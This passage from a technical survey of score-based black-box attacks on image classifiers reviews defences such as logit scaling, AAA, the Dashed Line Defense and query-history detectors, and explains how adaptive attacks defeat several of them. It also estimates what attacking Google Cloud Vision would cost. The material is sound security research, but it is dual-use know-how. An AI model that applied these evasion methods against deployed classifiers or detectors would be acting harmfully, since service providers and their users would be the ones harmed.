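so the classes keep their order and the label never changes. Take a picture with probabilities of 0.60 for cat, 0.30 for dog and 0.10 for fox. With m = 0.5 the service returns 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19, and with m = 5 it returns 0.97, 0.03 and almost zero. The true margin of 0.30 appears as 0.14 in one answer and 0.94 in the other.

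*Random Logit Scaling* compared these defences on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with an L-infinity budget of 0.05 and up to 10,000 queries. The table gives attack success rates, so lower is better for the defender.

| Defence | Accuracy lost | NES | Bandits | Square Attack | SignHunter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 99.5% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Input noise, 0.01 | 0.78 | 96.3% | 46.6% | 89.8% | 73.7% |
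| Input noise, 0.02 | 3.44 | 88.4% | 54.9% | 79.0% | 60.3% |
| Logit noise | 0.44 | 87.4% | 51.1% | 66.2% | 43.1% |
| Logit scaling, m from 0.5 to 10 | 0 | 79.4% | 25.7% | 59.9% | 18.8% |
| Logit scaling, m from 0.5 to 1,000 | 0 | 73.0% | 1.6% | 43.1% | 17.9% |

The scaling seems to work by making the search get stuck. Square Attack accepts only pictures that beat its lowest margin so far. Once the defence happens to draw a small m, the recorded margin is misleadingly low, and later improvements look worse whenever m is larger. The results at different query limits fit this explanation. With the widest range of m, Square Attack succeeded on 44.5% of pictures at both 1,000 and 5,000 queries. With input noise of 0.01, its success rate rose from 76.1% at 1,000 queries to 81.8% at 5,000.

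An attacker who knows about the scaling may be able to remove it with a single query. The logarithm of p_i/p_j equals m times the difference between the two logits, so dividing one such logarithm by another cancels m. For the cat picture, ln(0.60/0.30) divided by ln(0.60/0.10) is 0.39, and the scaled probabilities give the same value. This ratio reaches zero exactly where the label changes, so it can replace the margin in a random search. AutoAttack already uses a loss of this kind for networks whose logits are very large. The method needs at least three classes and enough precision, and it fails when a very large m causes the smaller probabilities to be rounded to zero. *Random Logit Scaling* tested its defence against averaging instead of this ratio.

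### Averaging the noise away

An attacker can send the same picture k times and average the answers, which is called expectation over transformation. The noise in the average shrinks in proportion to 1/√k, so halving it takes four times as many queries. *Random Logit Scaling* added this step to Square Attack and allowed 1,000 proposals per picture, which means up to 10,000 queries at k = 10. These are the success rates on 2,000 CIFAR-10 pictures.

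| Defence | k = 1 | k = 5 | k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input noise, 0.01 | 56.8% | 77.4% | 82.7% |
| Logit noise | 56.5% | 66.4% | 69.9% |
| Logit scaling, m from 0.5 to 10 | 40.5% | 50.5% | 55.5% |
| Logit scaling, m from 0.5 to 1,000 | 36.3% | 41.2% | 42.5% |

Averaging recovers much of the signal lost to input noise, but less of the signal lost to scaling. In a further test with k = 25, it raised the success rate to 97.0% against input noise of 0.01 and to 75.7% against the widest scaling. With k = 100, the rate against input noise fell to 83.7%, probably because 10,000 queries then allow only 100 proposals.

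These results weaken the paper's conclusion that its defence provides "genuine robustness" because extra queries barely help. That is true of queries used for more proposals, but the same number used for averaging helps a great deal. Still, an attacker who needs 25 times as many queries per step has lost most of the advantage of having scores, and a service can easily notice repeated copies of one picture.

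The figures are best compared within each test. With input noise of 0.01 and one query per proposal, Square Attack succeeded on 56.8% of pictures in the averaging test and 76.1% in the query-limit test, although both tests stopped after 1,000 queries.

### Repeating a query until the model errs

Randomness also helps attackers who don't search at all. Suppose a randomised classifier labels a given picture correctly with probability p each time. If the attacker submits that picture N times, the classifier gets every answer right with probability only

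p^N

If a defence withstands each independent attempt with probability p = 0.99, the chance that it withstands all of them is 37% after 100 attempts and less than 1% after 500. Lucas and colleagues call this the "Nag Factor", after children who repeat a request until a parent gives in. The attacker needs only the label, and the threat is realistic wherever an attacker can easily make many attempts and needs just one error, such as when trying to get a forbidden image past a filter.

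A deterministic classifier that draws its noise once and reuses it always gives the same answer for the same input. For a single query, its expected accuracy equals that of the randomised version. With more queries, the randomised version can do no better than the deterministic one and may do worse.

Lucas and colleagues tested randomised smoothing, which labels a picture by a vote among noisy copies. They classified 100,000 noisy copies of each CIFAR-10 test picture and grouped them into votes of different sizes. The randomised version's accuracy fell below the fixed-noise version's as attempts accumulated, even with the usual 100 copies per vote.

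The argument applies to input noise and logit noise, which can change the label, but not to logit scaling. Fixing the noise would protect a model against repetition but also cancel the benefit of RND. If v₁ and v₂ are identical, the noise terms in the linear model subtract to zero, and the attacker again reads the sign of every step correctly.

### Reversed slopes

A defence that changes scores by a fixed rule leaves nothing to average away. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Attack on Attackers* (AAA), proposed rules that make progress look like failure. Their method divides the logit margin into intervals of width τ, which they set to 6. In the linear version, a true margin l in an interval with centre c appears as

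displayed margin = c − (l − c)

Within an interval, the picture appears further from the decision boundary as it gets closer, so a true margin of 5 appears as 1 and a true margin of 2 appears as 4. The displayed margin jumps at the edge between intervals, where a true margin of 6.1 appears as 11.9 and one of 5.9 as 0.1. An attacker who reaches 5.9 records 0.1 as the best result and then rejects nearly every real improvement until a single change pushes the true margin below zero.

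The defence then adjusts the logits in 100 small optimisation steps until they have the desired margin. The same steps keep the highest probability close to a calibrated value, so predictions made with 80% confidence should be right about 80% of the time. *Random Logit Scaling* reports a calibration error of 2.2% with AAA, 2.7% without a defence and 4.0% with logit scaling.

Under Square Attack with an L-infinity budget of 8/255, the defended CIFAR-10 network kept 80.59% accuracy after 2,500 queries, compared with 67.44% for adversarial training, the best earlier defence. The defence did not make the underlying network more robust, and it would not have hindered a white-box attacker.

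An attacker who knows that the slope is reversed can simply look for higher margins. Chen and colleagues therefore designed a second version, which adds a sine wave to the true margin:

displayed margin = l − 0.7τ · sin(2π(l − c)/τ)

The slope is reversed around the middle of each interval and correct near the edges, so neither minimising nor maximising the displayed margin works throughout, but combining them does. *Dashed Line Defense* describes an attacker who lowers the margin until a set number of proposals in a row fail, then raises it until that stops working, and keeps alternating. On 1,000 ImageNet pictures classified by a RegNet-Y network, this cut accuracy under Square Attack from 61.7% to 41.5% with the sine version and from 79.9% to 17.5% with the linear version.

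*Random Logit Scaling* tested the same idea under the name Pendulum attack. On CIFAR-10, the success rate against the sine version rose from 45.80% to 81.42%, but the mean number of queries per success rose from 115 to 2,946. The alternating attacker has to cross every bump in the curve, so the defence slows the attack even when it fails to stop it.

### A broken staircase

The Dashed Line Defense, from February 2026, aims to mislead the attacker in both directions. It also divides the logit margin into intervals of width τ = 6, but it cuts each interval into narrow stripes and alternates between two formulas. For a true margin l between 0 and 6, with the default settings, the displayed margin is

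- 1.8 + 0.7l in the odd stripes, where a better picture looks better
- 1.8 − 0.3l in the even stripes, where a better picture looks worse

Each stripe is 0.12 wide. Suppose a picture has a true margin of 4, which falls in an even stripe and appears as 0.6. A better picture with a true margin of 3 falls in an odd stripe and appears as 3.9, so the attacker rejects it. No picture with a true margin between 0 and 4 can appear lower than 0.6. Switching to maximisation creates the same kind of trap with the two formulas exchanged.

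The paper proves a bound for a simplified version that picks between the formulas at random. If the true margin starts at 6 or more, and no proposal changes it by more than 1, an attacker who accepts only improvements has at most a 1/32 chance of success, however many queries they make. In the tests, ordinary Square Attack still fooled RegNet-Y on about 24% of the pictures. Many pictures probably start with a smaller margin, and the attack's first large squares can move it by more than 1.

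The tests used four tactics: ordinary Square Attack, alternating directions, accepting some worse images at a fixed rate, and accepting them at a rate that declines over time (simulated annealing). The table gives the lowest accuracy any of them produced with an L-infinity budget of 0.05 and 2,500 queries.

| Network | No defence | Input noise, 0.02 | AAA, linear | AAA, sine | Dashed Line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
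| WideResNet-50 | 1.6% | 53.1% | 22.2% | 36.8% | 60.9% |
| RegNet-Y | 3.1% | 53.8% | 17.5% | 41.5% | 66.3% |
| MaxViT-T | 15.1% | 73.0% | 40.6% | 56.3% | 81.4% |

Simulated annealing was the most damaging tactic against the Dashed Line Defense on all three networks. None of the four tactics averages repeated answers, which is the obvious response to input noise, so the input-noise column probably makes that defence look stronger than it is.

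The paper calls the Dashed Line column an equilibrium in which attacker and defender both play their best strategies, but this holds only among the tactics it tested. The formulas suggest a stronger attack. Within an interval, odd stripes produce displayed margins above 1.8 and even stripes produce displayed margins of at most 1.8, so an attacker who knows the settings can tell which formula applied and reverse it. A displayed margin of 0.6 must come from an even stripe, so the true margin is (1.8 − 0.6)/0.3 = 4. A displayed margin of 3.9 must come from an odd stripe, so the true margin is (3.9 − 1.8)/0.7 = 3.

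After this correction the attacker effectively has an undefended model again, using one query per picture. The defence then depends on keeping secret the width of the intervals and the height at which the formulas divide. An attacker could probably find both by blending slowly from one picture to another and plotting the displayed margin. The sine version of AAA is harder to undo this way, because several true margins can produce the same displayed margin.

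### Turning the gradient

AAA and the Dashed Line Defense use only the margin. In October 2026, *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* introduced the Gradient Confusion Defense, which also uses the network's Jacobian, the table of how each logit responds to each pixel. For every query, the defense searches for a probability vector whose apparent gradient points as far as possible from the true one, while keeping the label and trying to limit the total change in the probabilities. It requires no retraining, but the defender needs access to the network's internals, and each answer takes about 15% longer.

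Random search turns an angle between gradients into wrong decisions. Let θ be the angle between the gradient of the true margin f and that of the displayed margin f̃. A random small step u lowers one margin and raises the other whenever it falls between the two surfaces at right angles to the gradients, which happens with probability θ/π. The paper's theorem subtracts an allowance for curvature:

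P(wrong decision) ≥ (1 − s)² · [θ/π − (μD/√(2π)) · (L/‖∇f‖ + L̃/‖∇f̃‖)]

Here s is the share of queries that the service answers without distorting the scores, μ is the step size, D is the number of input dimensions, and L and L̃ limit how fast the two gradients can change. The defence sets s to zero. If the curvature were negligible, an attacker facing an angle of 50° would wrongly accept or reject at least 28% of steps.

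Curvature matters at realistic step sizes. On a CIFAR-10 image with μ = 0.01, the factor μD/√(2π) is about 12, so the bound is zero or negative unless the two curvature terms together are below about 0.023. Square Attack takes much larger steps, so the theorem explains the mechanism but probably guarantees little for an actual network under that attack.

The paper also reports the average angle during 100 steps of Square Attack on ten CIFAR-10 pictures. It stayed around 25° to 28° with the Gradient Confusion Defense and soon settled at 8° to 10° with AAA. By the θ/π rule, about 15% of decisions are wrong with the Gradient Confusion Defense and about 5% with AAA.

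Attack success fell far more than these angles would suggest. In a linear model, an attacker who follows a gradient 27° away from the true one still makes 89% of the normal progress. On a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10, with 1,000 queries and an L-infinity budget of 0.05, Square Attack's success rate fell from 99.38% to 30.71%. Its successful attacks took 11 queries on average, compared with 112 on the undefended network. Most of them must have come from the opening stripes and the first few large squares, after which the search nearly stopped. This looks more like the traps in the other defences than like slow progress in a slightly wrong direction.

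Under the same conditions, Square Attack succeeded on 80.52% of pictures against input noise, 47.31% against logit scaling and 43.41% against AAA. But AAA did better than the new Gradient Confusion Defense on the ImageNet transformer ViT-B/16, where Square Attack succeeded on 26.74% of pictures against AAA and 33.83% against the new defence.

For adaptive attackers, the paper ran averaging over ten answers and the Pendulum attack on ViT-B/16. These are the success rates.

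| Defence | Averaging | Pendulum | Higher of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAA, sine | 21.94% | 40.53% | 40.53% |
| Logit scaling | 36.19% | 23.55% | 36.19% |
| Gradient Confusion | 24.04% | 30.12% | 30.12% |

The paper treats 30.12% as the worst case for its defence, but ordinary Square Attack reached 33.83% on the same network. With that figure as the worst case, the defence's lead over logit scaling is about two points on 1,000 images, which chance could explain.

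Neither adaptive method fits the Gradient Confusion Defense. It returns the same answer to the same query, so averaging ten answers wastes nine of the queries. The Pendulum attack targets the regular waves of AAA. An attack designed for the Gradient Confusion Defense might look for patterns in how the defence chooses its false scores, but the reported figures don't measure how well that would work.

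The limit of 1,000 queries also favours the defences. When *Random Logit Scaling* allowed the Pendulum attack up to 10,000 queries against AAA, successful attacks took almost 3,000 on average, so a limit of 1,000 would have excluded many of them.

### Confidence, and the boundary that stays put

Honest users receive the altered scores too. For each of 1,000 ImageNet pictures, *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* added up the absolute changes in all the probabilities. The average total was 0.58 with the paper's own defence, 0.33 with logit scaling, 0.28 with AAA and 0.11 with input noise. A total of 0.58 means moving 29 percentage points of probability from some classes to others, enough to lower a confidence of 90% to 61%. The scores changed for every picture, and the smallest total was 0.07.

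The Dashed Line Defense can distort the confidence of a single answer even more. With two classes and its default settings, a logit margin of 5.9 appears as 0.03, so a model that is 99.7% sure appears to be 51% sure. This may not matter to someone who only wants a label, but it matters when a doctor sends uncertain cases for a second opinion, or when a system uses low confidence to recognise pictures unlike its training data.

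AAA, logit scaling, the Dashed Line Defense and the Gradient Confusion Defense all keep the original label for every picture, so they preserve accuracy but leave the decision boundary unchanged. An attacker who uses only labels gets the same answers as before, and *Dashed Line Defense* states that its method "neither helps nor harms" in that case. Input noise does affect such attackers somewhat, because it changes labels near the boundary, where they search.

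Distorted scores can therefore make an attack no harder than the label-only attack, because the attacker can always ignore the scores. Chen and colleagues argue that this is enough protection, since a label-only attack needs thousands of queries where a score-based attack needs dozens. The extra queries may deter an attacker who pays for each one or has to stay unnoticed. They offer much less protection against someone with a large budget, and none for pictures that the model already misclassifies after a few random changes of the full permitted size.

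## Observations of deployed systems

Most published attacks on real image services have targeted Google Cloud Vision, which returns labels for any picture a customer uploads. These tests date from 2018 to 2023, and Google has probably replaced the underlying models since, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

### Tests on Google Cloud Vision

Ilyas and colleagues carried out the first targeted attack on Google's image-labelling service in 2018. The service returned up to ten labels per picture, with scores that did not add up to one, and Google had not published the full list of possible labels. They tried to make the service label a photograph of skiers as "dog". The service did not return "dog" for that photograph, so they started from a picture of a dog and altered it to look more like the photograph of skiers, as in their laboratory attack on a model that returns only the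 top score.

The final picture still looked like the skiers, but the service labeled it "dog" with a score of 91%. The service also still returned "snow", "arctic" and "winter", which fit the original scene. The L-infinity budget was 0.1, twice the budget in the laboratory experiments. Ilyas and colleagues describe only this example and don't report a success rate or a query count.

In 2019 Guo and colleagues tested SimBA on a deployed image-labelling system. The attack tried to remove a picture's three highest-scoring labels from the list, using the highest score among those three as the loss. It succeeded on about 70% of 50 random pictures within 5,000 queries each, compared with 25% for a label-only attack. With so few pictures, SimBA's true success rate could be anywhere from about 56% to 81%. SimBA had done much better in the laboratory, but there it had to displace only one label.

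Researchers tested few pictures because of the cost. At $1.50 per 1,000 queries, running 5,000 queries on each of 50 pictures costs $375. Guo and colleagues left out most rival attacks because those attacks might have cost up to $150 per picture. Li, Ji and colleagues, who tried their low-frequency search on the service in 2020, also stopped at 50 pictures because of the price.

Attackers who prepare pictures on their own models need far fewer queries. *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* (2022) used 20 such models, changed each pixel value by at most 12 brightness steps, and changed the top label on 91 of 100 pictures with an average of 2.9 queries. *StyLess* (2023) prepared 1,000 pictures on a single ResNet-50, without using the service's answers to improve them, and changed the top label on 85.2%. Targeted attacks transfer less well. In an earlier test on the Clarifai service,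 which Ilyas and colleagues cite, only 18% of pictures prepared on other models received the intended label.

Changing the top label is a weak test on a service whose labels overlap. In a sample response that Google Cloud publishes, a picture of a street at night receives "Street" with a score of 0.873, "Snapshot" with 0.852 and "Town" with 0.848. A shift of about 0.02 would put "Snapshot" first, and the answer would still be right. Removing three labels is harder, but the labels that replace them may already have been on the original list. In the example that Guo and colleagues print, the labels change from camera equipment to "weapon" and "gun", which the service had already listed for the original picture at 53% and 61%.

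### The scores that services return now

Google's image-labeling service still gives attackers detailed scores. According to Google Cloud's *AnnotateImageResponse*, every label comes with an overall score between 0 and 1. The service returns ten labels by default, and the sample scores have seven or eight decimal places, so an attacker can see almost every small gain during a search.

Firebase's *Image Labeling* for app developers covers more than 10,000 labels and returns a confidence score with each. Oracle also documents that its image service returns a score between 0 and 1 for every label.

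Google gives less precise output for faces. It returns a number for its confidence that a face is present, but it rates attributes such as joy, anger and headwear on five steps from "very unlikely" to "very likely". Google says it does this to give customers "highly stable results across model upgrades", a reason unrelated to attacks, but the steps still hinder a search. An attacker trying to change the joy rating sees no effect until a change crosses one of four thresholds, which is little better than seeing only a label.

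Other restrictions are default settings. Google Cloud omits confidence scores from ordinary text detection unless the customer turns them on, which an attacker can also do. The default quota for celebrity recognition is zero.

Some language-model services return the probabilities of the words they generate, and researchers have used such probabilities to guide gradient-free searches as well.

### The price of a search

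Google Cloud's *Cloud Vision pricing* lists $1.50 per 1,000 pictures labelled, the same price that Guo and colleagues reported in 2019. The first 1,000 pictures each month are free, and the price falls to $1.00 per 1,000 after five million. Google Cloud limits each project to 1,800 label requests a minute by default, but customers can apply for more. It says such quotas are meant to promote fairness and reduce spikes in use.

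The table applies this price and this limit to the laboratory query counts. The calculation excludes the free allowance and assumes that the service is as easy to attack as the laboratory model.

| Search, for one picture | Queries | Price | Shortest time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square Attack, ResNet-50, average | 134 | $0.20 | 4 seconds |
| Rotations and shifts, coarse grid | 775 | $1.16 | 26 seconds |
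| SimBA, ResNet-50, average | 1,665 | $2.50 | 1 minute |
| NES, targeted, all scores, median | 11,550 | $17 | 6 minutes |
| Random-sampling check | 100,000 | $150 | 1 hour |
| Six-dimensional subspace, full grid | 531,441 | $797 | 5 hours |
| NES, targeted, label only, median | 2.7 million | $4,050 | 25 hours |
| Rotations and shifts, half-pixel grid, 299-pixel picture | 4 million | $6,000 | 37 hours |

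Neither the price nor the quota would stop a search guided by scores. New customers also receive $300 in credits, enough for about 120 average SimBA attacks. Exhaustive search can be expensive, depending mostly on how fine the grid is. Refining the grid of rotations and shifts from 775 points to half-pixel steps raises the price from about a dollar to $6,000 per picture.

Random search is usually limited by response time rather than by the query quota, because the attacker must wait for each answer before choosing the next query. If an answer takes a fifth of a second, 5,000 queries take about 17 minutes, although the quota would allow them in less than three. In grid search and random sampling, the queries do not depend on one another, so an attacker can send them in batches of up to 16 images per request.

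The number of queries an attacker can send depends on how the model is deployed. Suya and colleagues give the example of a model that runs on the attacker's own computer inside encrypted hardware, which hides the weights but allows unlimited queries. Someone who sends malware to a victim, however, may have no way to query the victim's detector first.

### Recognising a search from its queries

A search for an adversarial example sends many nearly identical pictures, and a service can look for them. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) proposed keeping a history of past queries to detect such searches. In the usual design, described in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023), the defence turns each incoming picture into a compact description and compares it with those of earlier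 queries. If the similarity to any of them exceeds a set threshold, the defence rejects the query or bans the account.

Feng, Hooda and colleagues (2023), in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*, compared four such defences.

| Defence | History | Comparison | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original version | One per account | Average distance to the 50 nearest earlier pictures, as encoded by a neural network | Bans the account |
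| Blacklight | Shared by all accounts | Hashes of short segments of pixels | Rejects the query |
| PIHA | Shared by all accounts | Hashes of local texture | Rejects the query |
| IIoT-SDA, for malware | One per account | Distance to the 11 nearest earlier files, as encoded by a neural network | Rejects the query |

An attacker with several accounts can spread a search over them, which defeats a history kept per account. Li, Shan and colleagues (2020), in *Blacklight*, therefore used one history for the whole service. Blacklight works as follows:

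1. Round the brightness values coarsely, so that very small changes usually disappear.
2. Cut the list of values into many short segments and compute a hash of each, a short code that changes completely if any value in the segment changes.
3. Keep a small selection of the hashes as the picture's fingerprint.
4. Reject the query if its fingerprint shares more than a set number of hashes with any earlier one.
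5. Clear the history every day or two, to limit storage.

If the defence rounds brightness values to multiples of 50 and an attacker shifts every value by one, only about one value in 50 rounds differently, so a segment of 20 values keeps its hash about two times in three. Each SimBA step changes a single pixel, so it affects only the few segments that contain that pixel.

In tests by Li, Shan and colleagues, Blacklight detected most attacks after two to six queries. It needed up to about 40 queries to detect the Boundary Attack, a label-only method that starts from an image of another class. When Blacklight rejected every query it detected, no attack succeeded. Blacklight's designers estimated that an attacker who waited for its query history to clear would need about three years to finish the fastest successful attack.

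That estimate assumes attacks that need many queries. Li, Shan and colleagues wrote that even the most efficient ones needed thousands, but under a generous perturbation budget Square Attack often succeeds within about a dozen queries, and sometimes on the first. Query-history detection cannot stop an attack that succeeds on its first query, and it has few queries to compare when the attacker prepares the image on another model and needs only about three.

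Legitimate customers also send similar pictures, which can cause false alarms. *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) lists this as a basic weakness of comparing queries one by one. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (Lee, Fang and Chang, 2026) measured false alarms by mixing attack queries with 5,000 ordinary pictures and 2,000 stills from cameras. On ImageNet, Blacklight detected 91% of the attack queries but had a 42% false-positive rate, mostly because of the camera stills. After tuning, it raised no false alarms but detected only 54% of the attack queries.

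The 42% figure is hard to interpret. Lee and colleagues define it as the share of flagged queries that did not come from an attack, and the detection rate as the share that did. The two should add up to 100% but don't, so at least one definition must be wrong. In a separate test with clearer definitions, Blacklight flagged every sequence of similar but harmless pictures.

Their own defence adds a second check based on the scores. During an attack, the score of the original class tends to fall, while the scores of harmless stills go up and down without a trend. The defence collects at least 15 similar queries and applies a standard statistical test for correlation over time to their scores. It detected all the attack queries on ImageNet, with a false-positive rate of 6%.

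The second check takes longer. On average the defence identified attacks within 20 queries on CIFAR-10 and 45 on ImageNet. Against an undefended network, with a generous budget, more than half of Square Attack's searches would have finished by then. The check would probably also miss pure random sampling, whose scores have no trend. One of Lee and colleagues' harmless controls was a single picture with fresh noise added each time, which is what a random sampler sends. Missing random sampling matters little at small budgets, where it hardly ever works.

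Feng and colleagues showed that a detector's reactions reveal something about how it measures similarity. Adapting attacks to use this information raised their success rate from almost 0% to almost 100% against all four defences in the table. Lee and colleagues report that their defence withstands the same adaptive method, but Blacklight had also withstood every countermeasure its designers tried before other researchers broke it.

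### Evidence on real attackers

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2022), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, who included staff of Meta and the security company Norton, looked for signs that criminals use such methods. They began with the AI Incident Database, which then held more than 1,600 reports of AI failures. A search for "evasion" found two reports, and one for "adversarial machine learning" found six.

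They also describe how Facebook filters spam through four layers of defence, which look in turn for automation, fake or stolen accounts, unusual activity and forbidden content. Only the last layer resembles the classifiers in laboratory studies. The first automatically blocks rapid series of queries. A blocked spammer does not learn which layer was responsible, and the same post may get different responses at different times. The step-by-step searches used in laboratory studies would therefore get little useful information, because the spammer sees neither a consistent response nor a score.

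The most detailed evidence comes from a commercial detector of phishing pages, which imitate a company's website to steal passwords. In July 2022 the detector analysed hundreds of thousands of pages and marked 9,174 as uncertain. Apruzzese and colleagues went through about 4,600 of these until they had 100 that might be adversarial examples. Most of the 100 used simple tricks. Attackers had changed the style of the company name in 25, blurred the logo in 23, and cropped it in 20. Some pages combined several tricks.

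The sample is biased because it excludes pages that the detector confidently judged harmless. A score-guided search usually stops just past the decision boundary, where a detector is uncertain, so the sample would include many of its results but miss attackers who kept going. The phishers could not have run such a search directly anyway, because they could not see the detector's scores. They could only buy the company's product and wait to see whether it blocked their page. Their simple tricks are therefore weak evidence of what attackers do when a service returns probabilities.

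In a 2021 competition, contestants had to alter ten phishing pages so that they looked the same but evaded seven detectors, each of which returned a probability. Four teams evaded all seven detectors with all ten pages, using 320, 343, 608 and 9,982 queries. The winners averaged about five queries per evasion, and the fourth team, which probably automated its search, averaged about 143.

The contest's winners had planned a method that needed many queries, but the ranking rewarded low counts, and they changed their plan when they saw that the leading team had used only a few hundred. Their solution relied on expert knowledge of web pages and took two people until the last day of the 42-day contest, while the third-placed contestant finished alone in 12 days. A real attacker may find a few thousand automated queries cheaper than weeks of expert work, so the result reflects the contest's rules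 more than what criminals would choose.

*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) points out that network intrusion detectors are not built for outsiders to query. It considers the most practical attack on them to be blind changes to the input, which need no feedback from the model. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviewed supposedly real attacks, mostly from MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, and found that some were carried out by academics who meant no harm.

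*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) also models an attacker who changes a file at random places and keeps the best result, without computing gradients. In the gradient-based attack, trying more candidates at each step helped only up to a point, because the gradient already identified the important places. Without that guidance, an attacker who picks places at random would presumably need more trials.

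These observations don't show how often criminals run score-guided searches. An attack that succeeds unnoticed produces no incident report, and the wrong answer looks like one of the model's ordinary mistakes. Apruzzese and colleagues concede that, without asking the attacker, they could not prove by inspecting a page whether it came from an algorithm or from educated guessing.

Query logs from services that return scores would be better evidence, because a search leaves a long run of similar images in them even when it succeeds. Only the providers can examine these logs, which would contain at most a few queries from an attacker who prepared the image on another model, and none from one who searched on a private copy of the model.
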